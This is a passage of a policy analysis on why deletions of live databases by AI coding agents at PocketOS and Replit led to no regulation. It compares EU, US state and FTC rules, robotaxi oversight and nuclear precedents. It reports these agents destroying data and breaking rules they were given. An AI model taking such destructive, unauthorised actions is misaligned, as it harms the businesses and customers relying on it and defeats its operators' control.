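Most of these thresholds govern when a company must report, and a legislature can still act on something smaller. They are therefore only indirect evidence for the small-harm explanation, showing which losses lawmakers thought worth hearing about. A threshold can explain official silence about small harms only if companies do report larger ones. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, searched accounts of 480 AI incidents for signs of compliance and found no evidence of a formal report in 82.9% of those to which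 they judged Article 73 relevant. But the duty to report was not in force when the incidents happened, so this figure doesn't undermine the explanation.

### PocketOS under each definition

PocketOS served American rental firms, so EU law did not cover the deletion. The table therefore applies the EU tests to a hypothetical identical company in an EU country.

| Definition | What the deletion satisfies | What fails | Could another description change the result? |
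|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | An AI system's malfunction led to harm | The harm to property was not serious | Unlikely; permanent loss of the data might have |
| California SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Arguably, loss of control of a frontier model | No death or bodily injury | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same, and the law is not yet in force | No |
| NIS2, "significant incident" | Severe disruption of a service | The company is too small for the directive to apply | No |
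| FTC, "substantial injury" | An injury that drivers could not avoid | Probably the amount of injury | Possibly |
| GDPR, "personal data breach" | Accidental loss of personal data | Nothing | No; it qualifies under any description |

Harm to property is the strongest ground for calling the deletion a serious incident under the AI Act. The OECD incident monitor classed it as an AI incident, in an AI-generated label, because of harm to "property and communities". The main difference is that the Act requires harm to property to be serious, and the OECD's definition does not. Thirty hours after the deletion, when Crane believed that three months of bookings were permanently lost, a provider might have had to think hard about whether the harm was serious enough. The case for serious harm became much weaker once Railway restored the data, well within the 15 days allowed for reporting.

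Losing customers' records arguably also infringes their right to data protection, but the loss would probably not be reportable under the Commission's draft guidance. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that only significant interference with rights on a large scale is reportable. Even a serious loss would not trigger Article 73, because a coding agent is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Only Anthropic, as the model's provider, might have had something to report under Article 55.

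SB 53 is the clearest test of the framing explanation, because the statute contains the words an alarmed observer would use. Even if everyone had agreed that PocketOS was a "loss of control", the definition also requires death or bodily injury, and a deleted database causes neither. The clause on deception requires no injury, but the agent did not deceive Anthropic. It deleted the volume openly and, when Crane asked, listed the rules it had broken.

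NIS2 fails to cover the deletion for a different reason, which has more to do with the size of the company than the size of the harm. In most sectors the directive exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover, and Crane calls PocketOS a small business. A booking service that loses its recent records for two or three days has plausibly suffered a severe disruption, so the same deletion at a company with 80 employees could have been reportable.

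The small-harm explanation fits poorly with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because the law's definition of a breach has no minimum size. As HSF Kramer points out, the definition expressly includes "accidental" destruction and loss, and has never required a human attacker. Because the rental firm decides how its customers' data is used, it would have to document the breach. It would also have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Some firms might reasonably conclude that losing car bookings was unlikely to do so.

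So the law does sometimes cover tiny losses. This doesn't much support the framing explanation, though, because the GDPR duty is the same whether people call the deletion a bug or a catastrophe. The duty also falls on the victim, so the authority would examine the security of the rental firm and PocketOS and would have no obvious reason to look at Cursor or Anthropic. In the United States, most state breach statutes cover the unauthorized acquisition of sensitive data, so the agent's destruction of every booking did not trigger them, though a leak of drivers' license numbers could have.

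A different description is most likely to matter under the FTC test. The drivers could not have avoided the injury, since they had no say in which tools PocketOS used. The benefits of coding agents are large, but they don't depend on leaving out a confirmation step, so they are a weak defense for leaving it out. It is harder to show that the injury was large enough. If a thousand drivers each lost two hours, valued at $25 an hour, the total would be $50,000, not counting the rental firms' own work.

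A deception complaint would avoid this problem, because the FTC does not have to prove substantial injury when a company has misled customers about something that matters to their decisions. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering or destroying live systems. It is arguable whether that promise was misleading, since "can stop" is weaker than "will stop". Still, false advertising is the description most likely to have brought the PocketOS incident under an existing law, though it is much less dramatic than loss of control. Crane made the accusation in the original post, in a passage contrasting Cursor's marketing with its record, but there is no public sign that the FTC took it up.

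### Adding up small harms

The FTC's *Policy Statement on Unfairness* (1980) excludes trivial harms but says that an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to a large number of people. The pest-control company Orkin raised annual fees on some 207,000 contracts that promised a fixed price, and collected a little over $7 million extra over four years, or about $34 per contract. A federal appeals court agreed with the FTC in 1988 that the injury was substantial.

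By a rough calculation, losses from agent mishaps were in the same range. If each of the 188 cases in Cyera's count had cost $57,000, the largest published figure for a single case, the total would be about $10.7 million, more than Orkin's customers lost. Most of the 188 probably cost far less, but Cyera could count only the cases it knew about, so the true total could be higher or lower. Reaching the $1 billion in California's definition would take more than 17,500 losses of $57,000, and even those would not qualify, because the statute requires the damage to come from a single incident.

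Orkin's customers were all harmed by one company's decision, whereas the deletions involved several developers, hosting companies and sets of permissions. To count the harms together, the FTC would have to identify a practice common to them, such as selling agents that can run destructive commands without confirmation. If it could show that the practice was prevalent, it could also write a binding rule against it. This is one of the few routes from small harms to regulation that needs no new statute.

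EU cybersecurity law already has a rule for combining small incidents at a single company. Under the 2024 regulation on digital providers, incidents that are not significant individually count as one significant incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and together exceed the financial threshold. AI law has no equivalent. Sidhu and colleagues list the question of how to count incidents when one model's harm is spread over many people or many separate deployments as an open problem.

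Whether the harms were small depends partly on whether the deletions count as one incident or many, and postmortems that name a different cause for each product are a reason to count them separately. The small-harm explanation is therefore strong for any single mishap but noticeably weaker for the whole series.

### Were the thresholds themselves a product of framing?

A defender of the framing explanation can object that legislators chose the thresholds based on what they had heard about AI risk. SB 53 supports this objection. Under its deception clause, a developer must report a deceptive model even if it has hurt nobody, but the law doesn't cover an agent that wipes out a company's records. Lawmakers evidently considered deception a sign of catastrophe and deletion a nuisance, most likely because researchers and AI companies had described the dangers that way.

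The objection is correct, but it supports a different claim from the framing explanation, which is about how developers described these particular mishaps. The FTC's test, the GDPR, NIS2 and the AI Act's definition all predate the Replit deletion, so no postmortem from 2025 or 2026 can have influenced them. There is also another explanation for the later delay to the AI Act, which Orrick attributes partly to the difficulty of producing technical standards.

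That leaves the two American state laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, two months after the Replit deletion made headlines, and New York settled the final wording of the RAISE Act in 2026, after several more mishaps. Neither legislature added the destruction of data as a trigger, though both could have. Legislators may have thought such losses too minor, believed that developers had dealt with them, or never considered them. Drafts, committee analyses and lobbying letters could show whether anyone proposed a lower threshold and, if so, why it failed.

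## The case that political conditions mattered more than harm or description

Even a large harm with an alarming description leads to no rule if nobody is in a position to make one. According to the political-conditions explanation, the United States was in this situation when agents began deleting databases. No federal agency was responsible for supervising them, no bill on the subject seems to have been ready, and the White House was trying to reduce AI rules. The best evidence for this view comes from California, where driverless car companies needed the state's permission to operate, so officials were able to take action over cars that had hurt nobody.

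### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event", also developed the best-known account of why governments take up a problem when they do. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), his account builds on an older "garbage can" theory of organizations, in which problems, solutions and participants exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon sorted these into three streams. The *problem stream* contains conditions people have come to see as problems, the *policy stream* contains proposals that experts have worked out and consider feasible, and the *politics stream* covers the public mood, interest groups and who holds office. A *policy window* is a short period in which the three can come together. Someone has to join them, and Kingdon called a person who invests time and resources in doing so a *policy entrepreneur*.

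Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that a proposal may have to exist before policymakers notice the problem, because their attention often moves on before anyone can design a solution from scratch. Most policy windows close without a change in policy. Crane's post about PocketOS held the public's attention for about a week. A legislator who wanted to respond in that week needed a rule that was already drafted, perhaps one requiring a confirmation step before an agent can destroy live data, and there is no public sign that anyone had written one.

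Even after an issue reaches the agenda, a law still has to pass. In *Alive and Kicking at 40*, Zohlnhöfer and Herweg describe a second round of bargaining, in which political leaders use concessions and package deals to assemble a majority. They also acknowledge an old criticism that scholars used the model to tell stories about past decisions instead of testing hypotheses. Any failed reform can be explained afterward by saying that the streams never met, so a fair test has to look for the agency, the proposal and the majority separately.

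### Washington from 2025 to June 2026

The federal body closest to the subject was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It studies AI systems and writes guidelines but cannot order companies to do anything.

In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on January 8, CAISI asked developers and researchers how to make agents secure. Most of the request concerned attackers, but it also covered the risk that an uncompromised model might threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of data. CAISI also asked how well people could undo an agent's unwanted actions, which fairly describes the Replit problem, although the notice did not mention Replit. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues,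 2026) reports that commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims to get agents "widely adopted with confidence", mainly through industry-led standards.

This is a problem for the framing explanation. CAISI, a federal office, had put unintended agent behavior under the heading of security, one of the alarming labels that should have made a difference. A plan for voluntary guidance followed, which was the most CAISI could offer.

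The FTC did have a stronger tool, its power to police unfair and deceptive practices. But Donald Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the FTC's chairman only one task, which was to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The order mainly targeted the states. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. A president can't cancel a state law, as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) explains, so the order relied on lawsuits and money. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts,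 according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

On March 20, 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that Congress "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. States would lose the power to regulate AI development but keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the White House document was not binding and gave little space to the risks of the most advanced models.

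The White House shifted its position somewhat on June 2, when Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. One clause rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. Even this was contentious enough that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

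Congress had several proposals but no majority for any of them. By December 2025, members had tried and failed at least twice to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, so opponents of regulation also lacked the votes. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would have imposed a *duty of care* on AI developers, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. It probably came closest of the federal proposals to covering an incident like PocketOS.

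On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft would require large developers to undergo independent audits, as IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes, and would establish CAISI in statute. In return, it could override three states' laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Ten days after the release, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, labor and civil society groups all objected to parts of it. The bill was still a draft when the Hugging Face intrusion happened in July.

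Political conditions explain the absence of a new federal statute well. They explain the lack of enforcement less well, because nothing in these documents prevented the FTC from pursuing a false advertising case against a developer. They are weakest at explaining the states' choices. Illinois legislators had passed a bill similar to SB 53 and the RAISE Act by June, so three legislatures had bills and the votes to pass them, yet California and New York still left out the destruction of data. Favorable politics was evidently not enough there, which suggests that the size of the harm, or how people understood it, also mattered.

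### What California did about robotaxis

Driverless cars show what can happen when an agency already has the authority to regulate. California has required permits for them since the 2010s, while developers of coding agents don't need a permit from anyone. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalized rules for driverless testing and commercial service in April 2018, and state law lets it add any requirements it considers necessary for safety.

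The incidents below range from a damaged road sign to a serious injury. Most of the details come from the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) and its analysis of a later bill, *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026).

| Date | Incident | Kind of harm | Immediate official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | A Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign | Property damage | The DMV withdrew the company's permit |
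| By January 2023 | Robotaxis blocked San Francisco traffic, for minutes or hours at a time | Delay | The county transportation authority asked the state to refuse Waymo's citywide expansion |
| August 2023 | Cruise cars blocked emergency responders, and one collided with a fire truck | Delay and a collision | Cruise agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet |
| October 2, 2023 | A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver's car had struck her | Serious injury | The DMV took away Cruise's permit |
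| December 20, 2025 | During a power cut, Waymo cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more | Delay | The mayor called Waymo's chief executive to have the cars removed |

Pony.ai is the most useful case for separating the three explanations. Tiny rounding errors in its software made the driving system shut down, and the car hit the divider within 2.5 seconds. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, found that Pony.ai had fixed the bug immediately, and it accepted the repair as sufficient for a recall of three vehicles. But a licensing body can suspend a permit before it hears the explanation, and Pony.ai had lost its California permit. By late 2022, the DMV had restored it only on the condition that a safety driver was in the car.

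The DMV was less effective at dealing with blocked roads. Until 2026, companies did not have to report stoppages to it, and it learned of them from social media and the news. When Cruise's cars got in the way of emergency crews in August 2023, the department's only formal power was to suspend or revoke the permit. It considered that too drastic and settled for the voluntary cut. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024) calls this an "all-or-nothing" approach. An agency that knows about a small harm may therefore still do little if its only penalty is far out of proportion to that harm.

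AB 1777, which became law on September 27, 2024, dealt with part of this problem. From July 1, 2026, companies must run an emergency phone line for first responders, fit their cars with a two-way voice link and move them out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. Assemblymember Phil Ting, who wrote the bill, had wanted police to be able to ticket the companies. Mission Local reported that a late amendment replaced tickets with "notices of noncompliance" sent to the DMV, and the law sets no penalty for receiving one.

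Official accounts differ on which incidents produced this law. The Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting's *Ting's Legislation to Improve Public Safety When Autonomous Vehicles Operate* (2024) called the bill "a direct response" to events including both the blocked fire crews and the dragged pedestrian. The committee's 2026 analysis names stalled cars alone as "the driving force". The law's content fits the committee's account better, since a phone line helps a fire crew stuck behind a robotaxi but would have done almost nothing for the pedestrian. But the legislature voted after the injury crash, and nobody can show that the bill would have passed without it. Before October 2023, the blocked roads had led to complaints and a voluntary cut, but no binding rule.

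The California DMV filled the remaining gap on April 28, 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let the department limit a company's fleet size, area or speed without revoking its permit, and that require companies to report every time a car gets stuck. The same rules opened California's roads to driverless heavy trucks, as the industry wanted.

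The December 2025 power cut is a better test of minor harm, because the complaints were about obstruction. One emergency dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo then updated its software to cope better with dark traffic signals, as a developer does after a bug. Legislators still wanted more, and by June 2026 the state senate had voted 27 to 9 for SB 1246, which would set fines for stalled cars and require one remote worker for every five vehicles. The committee's staff thought parts of the bill were unworkable, and the industry argued that the new DMV rules should take effect first.

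Robotaxis are still an imperfect comparison for agents. A stalled robotaxi can delay an ambulance, so it could do much more harm than it usually does. The complaints came from firefighters, dispatchers and a mayor, who have far better access to legislators than the founder of a small software company. Officials also had better data. As *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* notes, California's mandatory collision reports and mileage records make it possible to calculate an accident rate, and most kinds of AI incident have no equivalent. An agent that deletes records at a licensed business such as a bank would be a closer comparison, because a regulator can already demand changes there.

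### Why Three Mile Island led to no treaty and Chernobyl led to two

International agreement is the highest level on the scale of official response, and it requires stricter conditions than the lower levels. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, reviewed several historical crises to find out when they led to agreements between states.

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released a negligible amount of radiation and killed nobody at the time, but around 140,000 people left their homes. A presidential commission investigated, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reformed operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded its own inspection body that December. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began offering safety reviews to countries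 that requested them. No treaty followed, because the accident exposed faults that the United States could correct alone.

The explosion at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, spread fallout across Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it two days later, before the Soviet government had admitted the accident. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had experts whom both Cold War blocs trusted and lawyers who could draft a treaty.

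Severity alone doesn't explain the difference. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum rating as Chernobyl on the international scale but led only to a non-binding action plan. *The Option Space* concludes that agreements are more likely when five conditions are already in place.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Agent mishaps, 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing institution | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA | No; no AI body has comparable expertise and standing with rival states |
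| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes; the fallout led back to one reactor | Partly; logs show the command, but people dispute whether the agent, the permissions or the host was at fault |
| Cross-border harm | No | Yes | No; a Greek user lost files to an American product, but no country suffered |
| Political alignment | Little interest in a treaty | Yes; foreign pressure met a new Soviet policy of openness | No; the stated US policy is global dominance in AI |
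| Available solutions | Yes, mostly domestic | Yes | Partly; the technical repairs are known, but no draft agreement exists |

The mishaps partly meet two of the five conditions and don't meet the other three. Even the partial success on solutions makes a treaty less likely, because a hosting company can delay deletions by 48 hours without agreement from foreign governments.

This result should not carry much weight, however, because nobody seriously expected a treaty about deleted inboxes, and the small-harm explanation predicts the same outcome more simply. The Option Space also chose its cases partly because people often cite them in debates on AI, and it describes its conditions as a rough map and says they "overlap messily". Three Mile Island is more informative about domestic rules. The accident did almost no physical harm but led to extensive reform, in a country that already had a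 nuclear regulator. However, residents were frightened, official statements conflicted, and a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up had opened 12 days earlier, so how people understood the event mattered a good deal too.

### Whether politics is a separate cause

Political conditions are often connected to harms and how people describe them, and in those cases the political explanation doesn't compete with the other two. Kingdon's model includes both harms and their descriptions in the problem stream. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg discuss *problem brokers*, people who frame a condition as a public problem and work to make policymakers accept that frame. The political scientist Åsa Knaggård added this role to the model in 2015. Stone described much the same thing as a fight over causal stories. San Francisco's transportation authority acted as a problem broker when it collected scattered 911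 calls into a letter to the state's regulator. Crane tried to do the same for deleted databases, but without a public office.

Events also create institutions. The inspection body that American nuclear companies founded after Three Mile Island became the model for an international one after Chernobyl. According to The Option Space, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened a policy window in which several countries set up AI safety institutes, and CAISI is the American one under a new name. If the agent mishaps had been worse, or if more people had described them as a danger to the public, Congress might have created an agency for AI agents by now. The lack of an agency would then be a result of small harms and mild descriptions, and listing it as a further cause would be double counting.

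A political condition that existed before the first mishap can't be the product of how a developer described that mishap. California's permit system was complete by 2018, years before robotaxis blocked any fire crew, and Trump ordered the removal of "barriers" to American AI in January 2025, six months before Replit's agent wiped Lemkin's data. On those two points politics was an independent influence. The apparent lack of any proposal on destructive commands is harder to classify. Somebody could have drafted one in the nine months between the Replit and PocketOS deletions, but a defender of the framing explanation can argue that nobody did because each deletion looked like a bug that its owner had already fixed.

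## Why the lack of regulation after small mishaps cannot settle the matter

The three explanations give different reasons why officials did nothing after an agent deleted a database, but they predict the same result for a typical mishap. The deletion by Replit's agent did little damage, the company called it a fault it was fixing, and the federal government had neither an agency nor a congressional majority for a new rule. Any one of these could have been enough to prevent regulation, so the absence of a rule is very weak evidence about which of them mattered.

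### Causal pre-emption

*Causal pre-emption* occurs when one cause produces a result that a second, waiting cause would have produced anyway. The 2026 paper *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* gives an example. A small electrical fire starts in a warehouse storage room, and a night-shift worker puts it out before smoke reaches the sprinkler system's sensor. The worker, not the sprinkler system, prevented the damage. But if the worker had been on a break, the sprinklers might well have saved the room, in which case the worker made no difference to the outcome.

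This poses a problem for the common idea that a cause is something without which the result would not have happened. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory on that idea in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) treats pre-emption as the theory's biggest difficulty. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) says everyone now accepts that something can be a cause even if the result would have come about without it, though the encyclopedia cites one dissenter. In *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, Hitchcock (2007) describes a method for identifying the cause in such cases by holding the backup fixed at what it actually did. The sprinklers in fact stayed off. If they had stayed off and the worker had done nothing, the room would have burned, so the worker counts as the cause. Hitchcock adds that this method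 gives the wrong answer in some more contrived cases.

Suppose a lawyer at the FTC read about the Replit mishap, saw that the company was separating its test and live databases, and moved on. Describing the mishap as a fixable bug would then have kept the lawyer from pursuing it. But if Replit had said nothing, the lawyer might have asked how much consumers had lost, found that it was close to nothing, and soon dropped the matter anyway. In that case, the small harm would have been enough to stop the lawyer without the reassuring description.

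A simple formula makes the problem clearer. Let F be 1 if officials accept the fixable-bug account and 0 if they don't. Let S be 1 if the harm is too small to move them, and P be 1 if political conditions allow them to act. Regulation, R, is then

R = P × (1 − F) × (1 − S)

For Replit, the description was plausibly reassuring (F = 1) and the harm small (S = 1), so the formula gives no regulation (R = 0). Changing either F or S alone to 0 leaves R at 0. The formula is crude, because harms come in degrees and officials don't respond mechanically. But it shows that a useful test needs a case in which political conditions allow action and either the description isn't reassuring or the harm isn't small.

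Why officials stopped pursuing a mishap is a separate question from whether a different description would have changed the outcome. If an agency memo closed the Replit matter because the bug was gone, it would explain why officials stopped, but it would not show that an alarming description would have led to a rule.

People sometimes stop crediting whatever acted first when the backup is very reliable. If the fire had started in a bare concrete room with nothing else to burn, hardly anyone would say that the worker had saved the warehouse. Hitchcock suggests that when the backup's failure is too unlikely to take seriously, people may leave that possibility out of their causal model and so judge that the first preventer caused nothing. Whether the fixable-bug account "prevented" regulation therefore depends partly on whether a rule about deleted databases was ever a serious possibility.

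### Was regulation possible after these mishaps?

In political science, a *negative case* is one in which the outcome under study did not occur. Negative cases are nearly unlimited, so researchers need a rule for choosing among them. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) proposes using only those in which the outcome was possible. Researchers studying revolutions learn nothing from a stable country where nobody was close to starting one, but they can learn from Japan's Meiji Restoration in the nineteenth century. *Negative Case Selection* (Mikkelsen, 2017) recounts that the sociologist Theda Skocpol used that case because Japan's political crisis resembled the one before the French Revolution, yet no revolution followed.

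Including cases that were never candidates for an outcome can make an explanation of it look stronger than it is. *Analytic Induction for Social Research* illustrates the problem with mass protests against austerity measures that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had demanded. A researcher could study every less developed country, or only indebted ones on which the IMF had imposed severe conditions. The wider set includes many countries that had no dealings with the IMF and no protests against it. Each appears to confirm that IMF austerity causes protest, so the correlation comes out too strong. Small agent mishaps can inflate the small-harm explanation in the same way. Cyera counted 188 cases of damage by agents, and any trivial deletion among them that no rule followed would look like another confirmation.

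A researcher applying the principle has to decide how much of each suspected cause must be present before the outcome counts as possible. *Appendix F*, a methods appendix to a book on economic nationalism and state intervention, objects that this choice is subjective. It also argues that the principle works better for all-or-nothing theories than for probabilistic ones.

Agent mishaps add a further difficulty because the three explanations disagree about what causes regulation. If only a large harm makes regulation possible, none of the six mishaps passes. If an alarming description is enough, PocketOS passes, because Crane's post gave one. If favorable politics is enough, Replit passes, because California's legislature was two months from enacting SB 53 when the agent deleted Lemkin's data. Supporters of each explanation would therefore keep different cases, so the principle provides no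 neutral way to settle their disagreement.

Whether the mishaps could have led to regulation also depends on the level of official response. They could not have led to a new federal statute. Congress could not assemble a majority for any major AI bill in this period, so we can learn very little from the lack of a federal law on deletions. Enforcement and state law were more realistic. The FTC could have examined Cursor's advertising after the PocketOS deletion, and California could have added the destruction of data to SB 53. The PocketOS and Replit incidents could have led to responses like these, though only barely. The deleted inbox probably could not have led to anything beyond voluntary guidance.

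Mikkelsen argues that a negative case can still be useful if researchers trace how a possible outcome failed to occur within it. For Replit, that means examining the legislative record of SB 53. An aide's note reading "too minor" would support the small-harm explanation, and one reading "already patched" would support the framing explanation. Because of pre-emption, though, the other reason might still have been enough on its own.

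### How much ten silent cases are worth

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, describe a method for weighing rival explanations of historical events. It starts with the odds on one explanation against another and multiplies them by a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true:

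new odds = old odds × P(evidence | framing) ÷ P(evidence | small harm)

They recommend comparing explanations that exclude each other. The framing and small-harm explanations overlap, as the FTC lawyer's case shows, so the calculation needs versions of them that don't. In the framing version, officials would have acted on some of these mishaps if people had described them more alarmingly, while in the small-harm version they would almost never have acted, whatever the description.

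All the probabilities in this table are invented. The last column starts from even odds, which treat the two views as equally likely beforehand.

| Evidence | Probability on the framing view | Probability on the small-harm view | New odds, framing to small harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small harm, called a bug, with no regulation | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 to 1 |
| Ten independent cases of that kind | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.73 to 1 |
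| One small harm with an alarming description, followed by action | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 to 1 |
| One small harm with an alarming description, with no action | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.72 to 1 |

Ten small mishaps that led to no regulation lower the probability of the framing view from 50% to about 42%. A single small harm that led to action after an alarming description would raise it from 50% to about 91%, and it would take roughly 74 mishaps without regulation to cancel that one case. Fairfield and Charman suggest measuring evidence in decibels, where a tenfold change in the odds is 10 decibels. On that scale, the ten mishaps come to about 1.4 decibels and the single case with action to about 10. They cite the statistician I. J. Good, who held that one decibel is about the smallest change in belief that a person can reliably put a number on. They would call evidence decisive at about 30 decibels, so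 even the case with action is far from decisive.

With these numbers, one mishap that was described alarmingly but led to no regulation (the bottom row) counts against the framing view about as much as ten that were described in ordinary terms and led to none. PocketOS could be such a case, which would make it the most informative of the six mishaps. But if Crane's post wasn't alarming in the relevant way, because it gave public authorities nothing to do, PocketOS belongs in the top row and provides almost no evidence.

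### What the independence assumption hides

Multiplying the ten cases together assumes that, on either view, knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the next. That is false, because the same Congress, FTC and White House stayed silent each time. If the FTC's leadership had decided in early 2025 to leave AI agents alone, that one decision would explain why the agency stayed silent in every later case.

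Fairfield and Charman's method requires the probability of each new piece of evidence to take account of the evidence already counted. After nine silences, a tenth is nearly certain on both views and adds almost nothing. In the extreme case, where all ten silences have a single source, they count as one and the odds fall only to 0.97 to 1. Treating the silences as independent can give absurd results. If all 188 of Cyera's cases were treated this way and nobody regulated after any of them, the same arithmetic would favor the small-harm view by about 345 to 1, even though nobody had learned anything about what officials were thinking.

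The dependence between cases can also make the lack of regulation stronger evidence against the framing view. On that view, officials don't regulate because they believe the fault has been fixed, which should become harder to believe each time another agent deletes a live database. Suppose the framing view gives a 0.95 probability of no regulation after the first mishap, falling by 0.02 with each new one, while the small-harm view gives 0.98 every time. Ten mishaps without regulation would then reduce the odds on the framing view from even to about 0.26 to 1. A defender of the framing view has to argue either that officials never saw the mishaps as a series, which separate postmortems make plausible, or that the small-harm view should also expect growing pressure to regulate as losses add up.

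The tenfold figure for the alarming case needs a similar warning, because researchers look for such cases. Suppose someone searches 20 small harms with alarming descriptions and reports only that at least one led to action. On the small-harm view, the chance of finding at least one is still about 46%, so finding one favors the framing view by only about two to one. The analysis also has to count the cases in that search that led to no action.

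The table leaves out political conditions. If an agency acted because it already had the power to suspend a permit, the probability of that action might be 0.25 under the political-conditions explanation, close to the 0.30 under the framing view. The case would still be strong evidence against the small-harm view, but it would barely help decide between the other two.

### Four combinations of harm and description

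Crossing the size of the harm with its description gives four kinds of case.

| | People call it a fixable bug | People call it a loss of control or a security breach |
|---|---|---|
| Small harm | Framing: no action. Small-harm: no action. Political-conditions: no action, unless an agency already has the power. | Framing: action becomes much more likely. Small-harm: still no action. Political-conditions: action only where an agency, a proposal or a majority is ready. |
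| Large harm | Framing: no action, as long as officials believe the account. Small-harm: action is likely. Political-conditions: action only where the means are ready. | Framing: action is likely. Small-harm: action is likely. Political-conditions: no action if the means are missing. |

What counts as "ready" depends on the response, since a new statute needs more than enforcement does.

Most of the agent mishaps did little harm, and people called them bugs or user errors. Both the framing explanation and the small-harm explanation predict no regulation in such cases, so the lack of regulation can't show which is right. Such cases can still show the influence of politics, as when Pony.ai lost its California permit after a software bug.

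Small harms described in alarming terms and large harms described in reassuring terms can show whether framing or size matters more to regulation. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 may be an example of the first kind, though its size is open to argument. Large harms described in alarming terms can't separate the two effects, but if officials do nothing even then, the most likely reason is that they lacked the means or the votes.

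These comparisons work only if the cases have similar political conditions. Otherwise a researcher could attribute to the word "breach" an effect that a cybersecurity agency caused. If officials act after a developer calls a large harm a bug, either the size of the harm outweighed the description or they never believed the description, and only the second is compatible with the framing explanation. To tell which happened, a researcher needs evidence of what officials believed when they acted, such as a hearing transcript or an agency's stated reasons.

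## Whether small harms produce rules when they are described differently

Small harms have led to new laws before, and in one case to an international convention. In 1902 a prince was reportedly unable to send a telegram, in 1987 a newspaper published a judge's video rentals, and in 2002 an intruder reached a state payroll database. Nobody was injured and hardly anyone lost money. Each harm could have passed for an ordinary mistake or a commercial dispute, but influential people described it as something worse. Such cases can help show whether small AI agent mishaps did not lead to regulation because of how they were described or because the harm was small.

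| | Prince Heinrich's telegram, 1902 | Robert Bork's video rentals, 1987 | California payroll breach, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A courtesy message did not get through | A newspaper revealed a list of 146 films, none of them embarrassing | An intruder could reach names, Social Security numbers and pay details; no confirmed fraud followed |
| Who was affected | One passenger | One judge and his family | About 265,000 state employees |
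| How people described it | An affront to Germany and the abuse of a monopoly | An invasion of privacy | A theft that the victims heard about too late |
| Time to action | 17 months to a conference, over four and a half years to a convention | 13 months to a federal statute | About four months to a state law |
| What else was pushing for a rule | Germany's own radio industry and navy | A 1984 law on cable viewers' privacy; civil liberties groups | Rising identity theft; a privacy bill already in the legislature |

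### Bork's video rentals

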